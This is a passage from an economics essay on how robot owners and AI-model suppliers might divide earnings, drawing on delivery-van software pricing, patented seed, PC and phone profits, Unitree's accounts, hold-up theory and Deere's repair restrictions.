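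A charge per hour suits a supplier who can't see what owners earn, because hours are a rough guide to earnings and the robot's software can count them. A 60% share of revenue would bring in the same amount here, but only if the supplier could check each owner's revenue.

The three kinds of fee differ more in a bad year. The table shows a busy owner's income above the ordinary return under three fees that all cost her $18,000 in a normal year.

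| Year | Revenue | Flat fee of $18,000 | $9 per hour | 60% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 2,000 hours at $15 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Half the hours: 1,000 at $15 | $15,000 | –$9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Half the price: 2,000 at $7.50 | $15,000 | –$9,000 | –$9,000 | $0 |

With a flat fee, the owner bears the whole loss if she has too few customers or a price war lowers her prices. With an hourly charge, the supplier shares the loss from too few customers but not the loss from a price war. With a revenue share, the supplier shares both.

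Each fee also changes how people use their robots. If the supplier charges $9 an hour, no owner will have a robot rake leaves for a customer who offers $5, although the job costs the supplier perhaps 25 cents and the owner 50 cents in wear. A flat fee doesn't discourage low-paid jobs, which is why families with idle robots could push the price of work so low. If the $3,000 flat fee became a charge of $1.50 an hour, those families would accept no less than about $2 an hour, instead of 50 cents.

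A revenue share has different drawbacks. An owner who pays 60% keeps only $4 of every extra $10 she earns by working more carefully or finding better customers. She is also tempted to take cash and hide the sale from the supplier. A supplier that wants a share of revenue will therefore probably want to run the booking platform as well, where it can see every sale. A household that uses its robot only for its own chores has no revenue to share.

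Tesla charges a flat fee. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* lists a price of $99 a month for software that steers the car while the driver supervises. Tesla planned to stop selling the software for a one-time $8,000 in the United States from February 14, 2026, leaving only the subscription, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The subscription comes to $1,188 a year, only about 4% of the $30,000 a year that Musk forecast in 2019 a car could earn. But the current fee is for software that assists a driver, and Tesla's page warns that the price may change. A sole supplier of software that let a car earn $30,000 a year would have little reason to keep charging $99 a month.

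### Cheap vans, monthly software

Chinese makers of driverless delivery vans already sell machines on these terms. Their customers are mostly courier companies, which use the vans to carry parcels between depots and neighborhood pick-up points. The market leader, Zelos, sells the van cheaply and charges separately for the software that drives it.

Until mid-2024, a Zelos customer paid 220,000 yuan (about $31,000) up front. Zelos then cut the base price of its Z5 van to 49,800 yuan and charged 7,000 yuan a quarter for the driving software, Sun (2024) reported. In May 2025, Zelos launched the E6, a van for light parcels, at 19,800 yuan, with software from 1,800 yuan a month. 古 (2025), in *一部高端手机=一台L4无人车!九识E6以19800元重塑物流成本结构*, adds that customers had previously paid for software by the year and that Zelos would also rent out the vans.

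| Zelos van | Price of the van, yuan | Driving software, yuan | Total over five years, yuan | Software's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z5, July 2024 | 49,800 | 7,000 a quarter | 189,800 | 74% |
| E6, May 2025 | 19,800 | from 1,800 a month | 127,800 | 85% |

One year of software for the E6 costs more than the van. The Z5's price cut was also much smaller than it looked, because five years of payments total only 14% less than the old price of 220,000 yuan. The Wire China reports that the price of delivery vans fell from more than 1 million yuan to under 20,000 in a few years, but the lower figure matches the E6 without its software.

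The full cost has also fallen. Li Li, who runs a courier outlet, said a van with five years of driving software cost about 200,000 yuan at the start of 2024, 130,000 to 140,000 a year later, and 100,000 by September 2025 (Lu, 2025, *Chinese Couriers Buy More Self-Driving Vans as Product Prices Fall*). Since the body of a Z5 cost only about 50,000 yuan in 2024, much of that drop probably came from a lower software charge. Li's outlet went from 14 vans to 35.

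The suppliers had their own reasons for cutting prices. Li said more vans on the road collect more data, which improves the next version. An industry insider told Lu rapid growth also helps start-ups raise money at higher valuations. A manager at Neolix, Zelos's main rival, said makers offered monthly billing to price-sensitive customers. Monthly billing spreads the cost and shifts some risk back to the supplier if a courier can stop paying when business is poor.

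The van makers charge much less than the software is worth to a courier. iResearch's *2025年中国无人城配车行业白皮书* (2026) puts the monthly cost of an electric van with a driver at 8,233 yuan, of which 6,000 is the driver's pay. A driverless van costs 2,583 yuan a month, made up of 500 for electricity and 2,083 for the van, whose purchase price of 125,000 yuan is spread over five years. iResearch lists no separate software fee, so the purchase price presumably includes one.

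Comparing the E6 with the van and driver gives a rough idea of how much the supplier takes. Spread over five years, the E6's body costs 330 yuan a month, and electricity adds about 500. A courier could therefore pay roughly 7,400 yuan a month for the driving software before a human driver became cheaper. Zelos charges 1,800, about a quarter of that. The comparison favors the E6 because it leaves out the vehicle's lighter loads, insurance and repairs, but the gap is wide.

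Some of the saving goes to the people who send the goods. In Qingdao, the ride-hailing company Didi offers deliveries in Neolix's driverless vans. In a sample of orders there from March 2026, iResearch found an average price of 30.90 yuan for the driverless van and 93.18 yuan for an ordinary small van with a driver.

Zelos doesn't appear to be earning much rent yet. 中国证券报 (2025) reports that it has more than 70% of the Chinese market for driverless vans in courier and postal work, and that customers pay an average of about 3,000 yuan a month. The reported profit is a positive gross margin over a van's lifetime, which doesn't show that the company covers its research and overheads. Zelos seems to be keeping its fees low to gain market share, so they are a poor guide to what it would charge once couriers had no alternative supplier.

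### What seed companies take from farmers

The best measurements of how the owners of complementary inputs split a surplus come from farming. An American farmer owns or rents the land, owns the machines and does the work, but pays every year for seed containing a patented gene. The new technology produces a gain only when the field and the gene are used together.

Bt cotton, which went on sale in the United States in 1996, carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars. Monsanto owned the gene, and Delta and Pine Land supplied the cotton varieties that carried it. Farmers saved on insecticide and lost less of the crop. *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation* (Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson, 2000) estimated who gained in the first year. A patent lets its owner charge more than cost, and the paper counted that profit as part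 of the surplus.

Traxler and Falck-Zepeda (1999) explain in *The distribution of benefits from the introduction of transgenic cotton varieties* that estimates of this kind start from the difference between Bt and ordinary cotton in yields and pest-control costs. Cheaper production increases the supply of cotton and lowers its price, so buyers gain, and so do farmers whose costs fall by more than the price. Farmers abroad who don't have the new seed lose. The total also includes the income of Monsanto and the seed companies. *Introduction Of Transgenic Cotton Varieties*, also by Traxler and Falck-Zepeda, gives the results for the first two years.

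| Who gained | Share in 1996 | Share in 1997 | $ million in 1996 | $ million in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American farmers | 59% | 42% | 140.8 | 80.0 |
| Monsanto | 21% | 35% | 49.8 | 67.1 |
| American consumers | 9% | 7% | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| Rest of the world, net | 6% | 6% | 15.0 | 11.2 |
| Seed companies | 5% | 9% | 13.1 | 17.7 |
| Total | | | 240.3 | 190.1 |

Farmers kept far more than the core would leave to interchangeable owners facing a single supplier, for two reasons. First, they could go back to spraying ordinary cotton, so Monsanto could charge no more than the new seed saved them. Second, farmers with many caterpillars gained much more from the seed than those with few, so a fee low enough to attract the second group left plenty with the first. USDA's *Size and Distribution of Market Benefits From Adopting Biotech Crops* notes that a company asking too much for a new seed slows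 its adoption and may attract competitors.

The second-year results also show that farmers carried more risk than Monsanto. Total surplus fell by a fifth and the farmers' gain fell by 43%, but Monsanto's income rose by 35%. Farmers paid the technology fee by the acre, before they knew how bad the season's insects would be. Monsanto's income therefore depended on the area planted, while the farmers' gain also depended on the weather, the insects and the price of cotton. A robot owner who pays a flat model fee takes on much the same kind of risk.

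Foreign cotton growers did worse still, losing $21.6 million in 1996 because the extra American cotton lowered the price of theirs. Farmers on Cochrane's treadmill who are slow to adopt a new method lose in much the same way.

Later estimates for other crops give the companies more. Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry (2019), in *Valuing product innovation*, studied American corn and soybean seed from 1996 to 2011. They used data on seed purchases, rather than comparisons of costs and yields, to estimate how much more farmers would pay for a seed with a given trait than for a similar one without it. They then calculated how much less farmers and seed companies would have gained without the engineered traits. In the last five years of the period, the traits created $5.18 billion of surplus a year, and the seed manufacturers took 56% of it. The manufacturers did better in corn, while farmers did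 better in soybeans.

The rise from about a quarter of the surplus to more than half isn't a clean trend, because the crops and methods differ. Ciliberto and colleagues modelled the market for seed, not food, so some of the farmers' 44% may pass to food buyers or landlords. Still, 56% of the example robot's $24,000 would be a fee of about $13,400, not far from the even split under the Shapley value.

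A robot owner would probably do worse than a farmer when the supplier has no rivals. A farmer who refuses the patented seed can still grow ordinary cotton, but a robot does nothing without a model. Farmers can also reconsider every spring, whereas someone who has just spent $20,000 on a robot that works with only one company's model can't switch cheaply.

### When the whole economy pays a model fee

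*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models the same division across an entire country. The simulation tracks every payment among 2,000 households, a firm sector, a government and the rest of the world. Robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI works alongside people in office and professional jobs. Foreign companies own the AI, as American or Chinese companies would if the country were Britain.

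In Wossnig's analysis, factories can always build more robots, so competition pushes the return on them down to an ordinary level. But the trained model is hard to copy, so its owner charges more than it costs to run. In the basic version, only the AI in office work earns this rent, which is about an eighth of the country's output every year and leaves the country as a licence fee.

Wossnig then applies a model fee to robots too, describing a robot as hardware plus the software that runs it and noting that "the metal is a commodity anyone can buy." With the same markup on robot work as on office work, the rent that goes abroad roughly doubles, to about a quarter of output. The foreign companies reinvest it in the country and end up owning nearly all of its capital, compared with about 70% in the basic version. A tax on the machines' income barely slows this, because the profit comes from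 the model fee.

Wossnig assumes a markup that sets the rent at a quarter of the value that AI adds in office work. Office work makes up roughly half of the economy, so the rent comes to about an eighth of the economy. Applying the same quarter to the other half doubles the rent, so the doubling follows almost directly from the assumed markup. Wossnig calls the figure illustrative and bases it on estimates of the markups that American companies charge in general. Varying it from a tenth to two-fifths changes the size of the rent, but not which taxes apply to it. Wossnig also notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money, so the rent is a forecast about a mature market.

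The simulation also leaves out rival model suppliers who enter when fees are high. Wossnig instead represents competition with a single setting, chosen by hand, that ranges from no competition to enough to eliminate the rent. When competition eliminates the rent, the foreign companies' share of the country's capital falls from about 69% towards zero.

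## Rival models, open models and models that run on the robot

The strongest limit on a model fee is probably a second model that the owner could use instead. If only one company has a working model, her outside option, meaning the best she could do without her present supplier, is an idle robot. If a rival's model runs on the same robot, her outside option is whatever she would keep after paying the rival, and her present supplier can't leave her with less than that.

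### Two suppliers with equally good models

Suppose two companies sell equally good models for the example robot, each for $3,000 a year. Serving one more owner costs either company $500 a year. If one cuts its fee to $2,900, it wins the other's customers and still makes $2,400 a year on each. The other can then cut its fee to $2,800, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the fee reaches $500.

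Rival models lower the fee, but this raises owners' income only where something else keeps new owners out. At a fee of $500, the robot costs $6,500 in its first year, or $3.25 for each hour it works. Where anyone can buy a robot, the price of the work falls to that level, and owners still earn only the ordinary return. Customers gain, because they would have paid $11.50 an hour under a sole supplier. In the town that allows only ten robots, the price stays at $15, and each owner keeps $23,500 a year above the ordinary return instead of almost nothing.

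A fee of $500 also pays nothing towards the research that produced the model. Two suppliers might see this and keep their fees up without discussing it, or one might run out of money and leave the other as the only supplier. A price war between them may therefore not last, unless one has another reason to keep its fee low.

### What a better model can charge

A supplier with a better model can charge more than its rival, up to the value of the difference. Suppose the better model gets 40% more work out of the robot in the same 2,000 hours a year. While work sells for $5 an hour, the extra work, equal to 800 hours at the rival model's pace, is worth $4,000 a year to the owner. If the rival charges $500 a year, the better supplier can charge up to $4,500. Above that, the owner would earn more with the rival's model.

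The $4,000 depends on the price of the work, so the better supplier's highest fee does too.

| Situation | Price per hour | Value of the extra work | Highest fee | Rent per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can buy a robot | $3.25 | $2,600 | $3,100 | $0 |
| Price has not yet settled | $5.00 | $4,000 | $4,500 | $3,500 |
| Ten permits | $15.00 | $12,000 | $12,500 | $23,500 |

In every row, an owner who pays the highest fee keeps what she would have kept with the rival's model. The improvement benefits the company that made it. (The last row assumes that the extra work doesn't lower the price.)

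The fee depends on how much more an owner earns with the better model than with its rival. If the rival improves enough to earn an owner another $1,000 a year, the most the better supplier can charge falls by $1,000 a year, so owners can benefit even if none of them switches.

### Open and closed robot models

The cheapest rival is a model with no fee. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, subject to its licence. A closed model stays under its supplier's control, whether the supplier runs it on remote computers or installs it for a customer. Robot owners in 2026 can find both kinds.

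| Model | Company | How others can use it |
|---|---|---|
| π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | Download the weights |
| Physical Intelligence's newest models | Physical Intelligence | Through the company's servers |
| GR00T | Nvidia | Download the weights |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | Download the weights; small enough for an ordinary computer |
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 and UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Unitree | Download the weights |
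| Dream-1 | Dream Labs | Through the company's service, which charges by operating time |
| Gemini Robotics | Google DeepMind | Closed; one version runs on the robot |
| Skild Brain | Skild AI | Closed; for robots from many makers |
| Helix | Figure | Closed; in Figure's own robots |
| Tesla's driving and robot software | Tesla | Closed; in Tesla's own machines |

Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes models but no robots, includes three models in *openpi*, its public collection of software. It trained them on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The public version of the newest, π0.5, lacks some parts of the original, including the part that breaks a job into smaller steps, according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*.

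The company's later models are closed. In October 2026, it opened a test version of a paid service to outside developers, which Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes. Developers upload recordings from their own robots, the company trains a model further on them, and the robots then call that model over the internet. One of its recent models, π0.7, came out in April 2026 and matched the company's own specialist models on several tasks, according to 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*

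Physical Intelligence therefore competes with its own free model. A developer will pay for the service only as much as it gains over π0.5 from having the newest model and from having someone else train and run it.

Other suppliers are entering the market. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026) reports that Serve Robotics, Palladyne AI and Agility Robotics now sell other companies the software they wrote for their own machines. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are also working on models for robots, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. 彭's *当“部署公司”出现，具身智能开始寻找“商业模型”* (2026) notes that Figure has described Helix 3.0, the next version of its model, but not how it will make money from it.

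Investors still expect someone to earn a lot from robot models. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence had no revenue but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). A 5% return on $20 billion is $1 billion of profit a year. If each robot brought in the example's $3,000 fee and cost $500 to serve, earning that much would take 400,000 robots, before any spending on research. Unitree had built only about 18,000 humanoids by August.

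### How far apart the models are

If open models are almost as good as closed ones, closed suppliers can't charge much. But the public tests mainly compare open models with each other. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports results for four models that were trained further under the same procedure, with 50 demonstrations, and then tested in two simulated settings, LIBERO (mostly simple tabletop jobs) and RoboCasa (kitchen jobs).

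| Model | LIBERO, success | RoboCasa, success | RoboCasa, picking up and placing things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| π0 | 94.4% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 41.4% | 21.5% |
| The researchers' own model | 97.9% | 50.0% | 35.3% |

On the easy jobs, only four percentage points separate the best model from the worst, so an owner would have little reason to pay extra for any of them. In the kitchen the gap is 14 points, and even the best model fails half the time. A supplier can probably charge a premium for hard jobs long after the easy ones have become cheap. The researchers tested their own model against other people's, so its lead deserves some caution.

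*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares six models that anyone can run. It tests them on LIBERO and two related sets of tasks, and also measures how they perform as running software. Neither study includes Gemini Robotics, Helix or Physical Intelligence's newest model, so neither measures the gap between open and closed models that would set a closed supplier's fee.

### What it takes to change the model

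An owner who hears of a better or cheaper model needs five things to get it working on the robot she already has, and a household could lack any of them.

**Access to the motors and sensors.** The new model has to receive camera images and joint positions and send commands back. Unitree publishes software for this, and its prospectus (2026) describes support for buyers who add parts or write their own programs. Unitree charges more for the developer version of its G1 robot than for the basic one, so buyers pay extra for this freedom. On a machine such as 1X's NEO, the maker decides what software runs, and the owner can't connect a new model without the maker's help. The sales contract may also forbid it.

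A model trained on one pair of arms may work poorly on another with a different reach, grip or camera position. Li Yuan (2026) reports in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* that Dream Labs designed Dream-1 for robots it was not trained on, but mainly those with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers. In the company's simulated tests, further training helped most of the robots, but not all, follow instructions better.

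Models are getting better at transferring skills between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Its training had covered other jobs on the industrial arms, but had no examples of them folding anything. Another company, Almond, used Physical Intelligence's service for four days to get its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly.

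Almond is a robotics company, though, and a household would find the process much harder. Someone first steers the robot through the job many times to record examples. The model trains on the recordings, then tries the job itself. When the robot makes a mistake, such as letting an egg slip, a person takes over and shows it how to recover. The next round of training includes recordings of these corrections. Li Yuan estimates that perhaps a thousand people in China can really use the tools for this. Physical Intelligence expected people to use π0 mainly by training it further on data from their own robots.

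The cost per owner of adapting a free model depends on how many people own the same robot. Suppose the work costs $10,000 for the example robot. Spread over five years at 5% interest, that is about $2,310 a year for an owner who pays alone, or $2.31 a year each if a thousand owners share the bill. Owners of a common robot can therefore stop relying on the supplier's model more easily than owners of a rare one, and buyers might reasonably check how many others own a machine before they choose it.

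**Enough computing power.** The new model has to run on the robot's computer or on a remote one that the robot can reach quickly.

A regulator or insurer that accepted a machine with one model may not accept it with another. California, for example, issues its permits for driverless cars to the companies that test or deploy them, so an owner who installed different driving software could not rely on the maker's permit. Fewer rules apply to cleaning robots, but an owner who replaced the maker's software would find it harder to blame the maker for an accident.

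Ecosyste.ms lists openpi under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The converted π0.5 weights on Hugging Face carry Google's Gemma licence, because π0.5 builds on a Google model. That licence also permits commercial use but prohibits a list of uses. Some other developers publish weights for research only, so an owner who rents out her robot has to check the licence for the version she installs.

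These steps increase what the present supplier can charge. If the rival model costs $500 a year, the present one is worth $4,000 a year more to the owner, and switching would cost her $2,310 a year, she will pay up to $6,810 a year to stay. If a thousand owners share the switching cost, the limit falls to about $4,502.

Most owners will never take these steps themselves, but a dealer, a repair shop or a rival robot maker could take them for thousands of owners at once. The current supplier has to account for that possibility when it sets its fee.

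### Running the model on the robot or in the cloud

A robot that runs its model on board keeps working when the connection fails, and its owner doesn't pay to use someone else's computers. But a bigger on-board computer costs more, gives off more heat and drains the battery faster. Li Yuan expects these limits to matter more as models grow.

Engineers can partly hide the delay in remote computing. The robot sends its camera pictures and joint positions to the server, and the model sends back a short stretch of movement instead of a single command. While the robot carries out that stretch, the server works out the next one, and the robot's own software joins the two. A delay shorter than the stretch doesn't interrupt the work, but if the connection drops for longer, the robot has to stop or fall back on simpler software. Most of the early projects that Physical Intelligence describes ran this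 way, in places as far apart as Japan and Switzerland, and some had trouble with their connections.

Smaller models make the on-board option cheaper. Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60%, and its versions run on a small Nvidia computer with 8 GB of memory, where the original ran out of memory. AIAIAI.FYI reports that one of them scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces test, compared with 20.5% for the original. Shrinking a model therefore need not make it worse, although both scores are low for a robot that has to work unattended.

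For the example robot, running the model on board might cost about the same as running it remotely. If a better on-board computer added $2,000 to the purchase price, it would cost the owner about $462 a year over five years, while running the model remotely costs the supplier $500 a year. But the supplier can withdraw a remote model, whereas an open model on the owner's computer keeps running at no further charge, whatever its publisher does.

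A closed model that runs on the robot gives the owner much less protection. Tesla charges $99 a month for its driver-assistance software, even though the software runs on a computer in the car that the owner has already paid for.

### Personal computers and Android phones

Personal computers are the usual example of a machine whose maker earns little while the suppliers of its essential parts earn a lot. Many companies built PCs that ran the same programs, so buyers could easily choose the cheapest. Nearly all needed Microsoft's Windows, and most had an Intel processor. The companies' accounts for financial years ending in 2012 or early 2013 show how unequal the results were.

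| Business | Revenue, $ billion | Profit, $ billion | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Windows division | 18.4 | 11.5 | 62% |
| Intel's PC chip division | 34.3 | 13.1 | 38% |
| Hewlett-Packard's PC division | 35.7 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Lenovo | 33.9 | 0.8 | 2% |

Microsoft and Intel took 91% of the profit in the table, but the table includes only two PC makers, Hewlett-Packard and Lenovo, which sold about three in ten of the world's PCs. If the other makers had earned as much per PC, PC makers as a group would have earned about a quarter of the combined profit.

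Throughout this period, PC makers could have saved the cost of the Windows licence by installing Linux, a free and open operating system. Few did, because most buyers wanted programs that ran only on Windows. A free rival limits the price of the leading product only if it is nearly as useful to buyers. The robot model π0.5 might turn out like Linux, free and useful to engineers, while households pay for another model.

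Android phones had a free operating system from the start. Google publishes Android's core and earns its money from advertising and its app store. But most phone makers didn't make large profits from the saving, because they all had it and competed on price. Apple makes both its phones and their operating system, and doesn't license the system to other companies. Counterpoint Research estimated that in the second quarter of 2021 Apple sold 13% of the world's phones and made 75% of the industry's operating profit, while all the Android makers together shared most of the rest.

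If most robots ended up running an open model, customers would probably gain most, as phone buyers did. An open model is most likely to last if its publisher earns money from something that goes with it, as Google did from advertising. Nvidia sells the chips that robot models run on, and Unitree sells robots, so both gain when good models are free, just as a company that sells only models gains from cheap robot bodies. A publisher whose only product is the model has less reason to keep giving away its best work, and Physical Intelligence has already put its newest models behind a paid service.

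### Unitree's profits

Robot makers need not follow the PC makers. Unitree's margins rose even as its prices fell. In 2025, it had revenue of 1.70 billion yuan and an adjusted net profit of 591 million, or 35% of revenue, according to its prospectus. The adjustment leaves out unusual items, chiefly a large one-off charge for employee shares.

| Year | Average humanoid price, yuan | Average robot-dog price, yuan | Humanoids sold | Gross margin |
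|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 593,400 | 38,300 | 5 | 44% |
| 2024 | 260,400 | 32,300 | 412 | 57% |
| 2025 | 166,400 | 30,300 | 5,215 | 60% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. Much of the fall in the average humanoid price came from smaller robots, but the robot dogs also became about a fifth cheaper.

Unitree's costs seem to have fallen faster than its prices, because it designs its own motors, gears and sensors and makes them in large numbers. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, estimate that joints account for 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. They estimate a gross margin of about 67% on a G1 priced at $27,300. That price is about twice the Chinese price of the basic G1, so it is probably for a better-equipped version.

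Unitree's profit is unusual even among robot makers. Its prospectus compares it with four Chinese rivals, three of which lost money in 2025. UBTech lost 715 million yuan, more than Unitree earned. Deep Robotics, the only one of the four to make a profit, earned 15 million yuan. A company can earn economic rent on robot bodies while it builds them much more cheaply than its rivals do, and Unitree's lead may already be shrinking.

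In the first nine months of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose by 56% but its adjusted profit fell by 19%, to 349 million yuan, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Gross margin fell from 58% to 51% over the three quarters. 胡 (2026) reports in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that Agibot shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of the year and that prices of some robots were falling.

Unitree is also spending much more on research, especially on models. Its research spending nearly tripled in those nine months, to 263 million yuan, and the company planned to put 2.02 billion of the 4.20 billion yuan it sought from its share sale into models for its robots. By the end of 2025, it had not used its own general-purpose model at scale in the robots it sold. Unitree earns 35% on hardware but is evidently not confident that hardware will stay the profitable part of the business.

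### Why the maker's profit isn't the owner's

The maker's profit is part of the price a Unitree buyer pays, so these figures aren't necessarily good news for robot owners. If the example robot's maker had Unitree's 60% gross margin, the $20,000 machine would cost $8,000 to build. About $2,770 of the owner's $4,620 yearly user cost would go towards the other $12,000, and she would have to earn that back from her customers before earning anything for herself.

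She also doesn't gain if the maker's profit disappears. If rival makers forced the price of a new robot down to $8,000, customers would get the saving, as with any price cut, and her year-old robot would be worth $6,400 instead of $16,000.

Unitree's profit goes to its shareholders. The company sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each when it listed in August 2026, and they traded at 666 yuan on October 29, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The 99,000 yuan price of a basic G1 would have bought 656 shares at the offer price, worth about 437,000 yuan by October 29. A G1 from early 2025 was worth about 50,000 yuan second-hand by mid-2026, though its owner may also have earned money by hiring it out.

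The comparison makes the shares look better than it should, because few people can buy at an offer price and nobody could have known what would happen next. Someone who bought when the shares reached 1,100 yuan had lost 39% by the end of October. But a shareholder owns part of the profit on every robot Unitree sells and part of whatever its models earn, while a robot's owner has a machine that loses value each time Unitree finds a cheaper way to build one.

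## Price rises and repair limits after purchase: the case of tractors

A person choosing a robot can avoid an expensive AI model by buying a different machine. Once she has paid $20,000 for a robot that runs only one company's model, she can only pay the fee or leave the robot idle, so the company has room to raise the fee. Owners of computerized tractors have had a similar problem for years, mostly with repairs.

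### How far the fee can rise

At the competitive price of $4.50 an hour, the example robot brings in $9,000 a year. After $1,000 for upkeep and $3,000 for the model fee, the remaining $5,000 covers the first year's user cost. Suppose the supplier raises this one owner's fee to $7,000. That leaves her $1,000 a year, and she would not have bought the robot on those terms. But she has already spent the $20,000. If nobody will buy the robot from her and the price of the work doesn't change, she will keep running it until the fee reaches about $8,000, because stopping would leave her with nothing.

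Economists call this hold-up. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account in 1978, with the example of a printer who installs a press and rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and owning it costs $4,000, so the printer breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500 and the printer will still accept.

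A machine's "quasi-rent" is its income above what it would earn in its next-best use. The owner in the example earns no rent, because her income only covers her costs, but she has $5,000 a year of quasi-rent to lose. Competition can therefore reduce her income to the ordinary return, and her supplier can then take that $5,000 as well.

Competition from a rival model limits how much a supplier can raise its fee. If a rival charges $3,000 a year and switching would cost the robot's owner $2,000 a year, she will pay her present supplier up to $5,000 a year. That switching cost, spread over five years, is equivalent to a single payment of about $8,660. An owner whose robot is nearly worn out has fewer years over which to spread that sum, so she will pay a higher fee before switching.

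| Years of work left in the robot | Switching cost per year | Highest fee she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $3,180 | $6,180 |
| 2 | $4,660 | $7,660 |
| 1 | $9,090 | $8,000 |

In the last row she would rather stop working the robot than switch.

She may also be able to sell the robot. After one year it is worth $16,000 to somebody who pays the normal fee, and keeping it for another year would cost her $4,800 in lost value and interest. She would therefore sell once her own fee rose above $3,200. To charge more than that, the supplier has to apply the higher fee to whoever owns the robot, which lowers the resale price too.

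Suppose the supplier raises the fee to just under $8,000 for all 31 robots in the example town. No owner stops using a robot, the price of the work stays at $4.50 an hour, and the supplier collects almost $155,000 a year more, all of it from the owners. Customers start to pay more only as the robots wear out, because nobody will buy a new one until the work sells for $7 an hour. At that price the town has 26 robots, and their owners earn the ordinary return again. Most of the loss falls on the people who owned a robot when the fee went up.

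### Why buyers might get the money back in advance

The main reply to this argument is that buyers can anticipate the price rise. Suppose everyone knows that a maker which also supplies the model will charge $5,000 a year for it instead of $3,000. The extra $2,000 a year is worth $8,660 to the maker at the time of sale, so competing makers would cut the robot's price by up to that amount, to about $11,340. After the full cut, the buyer pays $2,620 a year for the machine, $1,000 for upkeep and $5,000 for the model. The total is $8,620 a year, the same as for the example robot at $20,000 with a $3,000 fee.

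In their 2007 review of research on switching costs, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer called this pattern "bargains then ripoffs". A familiar example is a cheap printer with expensive ink. The Chinese driverless vans that cost less than a year of their own software are priced similarly, though their buyers know the software charge from the start.

The refund depends on buyers calculating the cost correctly. A buyer who expects the fee to stay at $3,000 thinks a robot priced at $11,340 costs only $6,620 a year, and she may choose it over an honest rival's at $20,000. She then pays an extra $2,000 a year, and although the market is competitive, others can't undercut her supplier. Buyers who understand this can protect those who don't, but only if the maker has to offer everyone the same terms.

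The US Supreme Court considered repair limits after purchase in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Independent firms serviced Kodak's copiers, often for less than Kodak did, until Kodak stopped selling them parts. Kodak argued that it couldn't overcharge for service because it faced strong competition in selling copiers and buyers would go elsewhere. The court refused to accept this without a trial. It reasoned that buyers may find it hard to work out what a machine will cost over its life, and that existing owners may put up with a higher price because switching is expensive. A jury later found against Kodak.

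The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that harm of this kind would usually be small. A maker that exploits its existing customers damages its reputation with new ones, and large buyers can sign long service contracts before they commit. But Shapiro's argument is weaker for a company that has many old customers and few new ones. Suppose that raising its fee by $2,000 a year would lose a robot maker 5,000 sales, each worth $5,000 in profit. With 2,000 robots in use, it would gain $4 million a year and lose $25 million, but with 50,000 in use it would gain $100 million a year for the same loss. Early buyers of home robots may therefore get fair treatment for several years and then face a sharp fee increase when sales slow down.

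Competition also has to be strong enough to force the refund. Farrell and Klemperer thought switching costs were more likely to raise average prices than lower them, partly because a company with many captive customers has less reason to cut its price to win new ones. Even a full refund doesn't remove all the harm. An owner who paid little for a machine but pays a lot for each repair will put off repairs that may cost the repairer very little to do.

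### What Deere's software locks

Deere & Company, which sells under the name John Deere, is the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States. Its tractors and combines contain small computers, called electronic control units, that monitor and run particular functions. A mechanic has to connect to these computers to find many faults, and a new part may not work until software matches it to the machine.

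Deere wrote a program for this, Service ADVISOR, and gave the full version only to its authorized dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could pay for Customer Service ADVISOR, but it couldn't do all repairs, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said when it sued Deere in January 2025. Deere also withheld the information other companies would need to write a full repair program, although car and truck makers supply such information.

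The functions that Deere has now agreed to open give a good idea of what it used to keep to its dealers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lists 27 functions and resources, including some, such as viewing manuals, that owners could already partly use. Among them are:

- clearing fault codes and running tests to confirm that a repair worked;
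- resetting electronic locks that stop the machine from running;
- replacing and reprogramming control units;
- replacing an engine;
- restarting a machine after its emissions system has shut it down.

A farmer who owned a tractor outright could have the right replacement part and still need a dealer to activate it.

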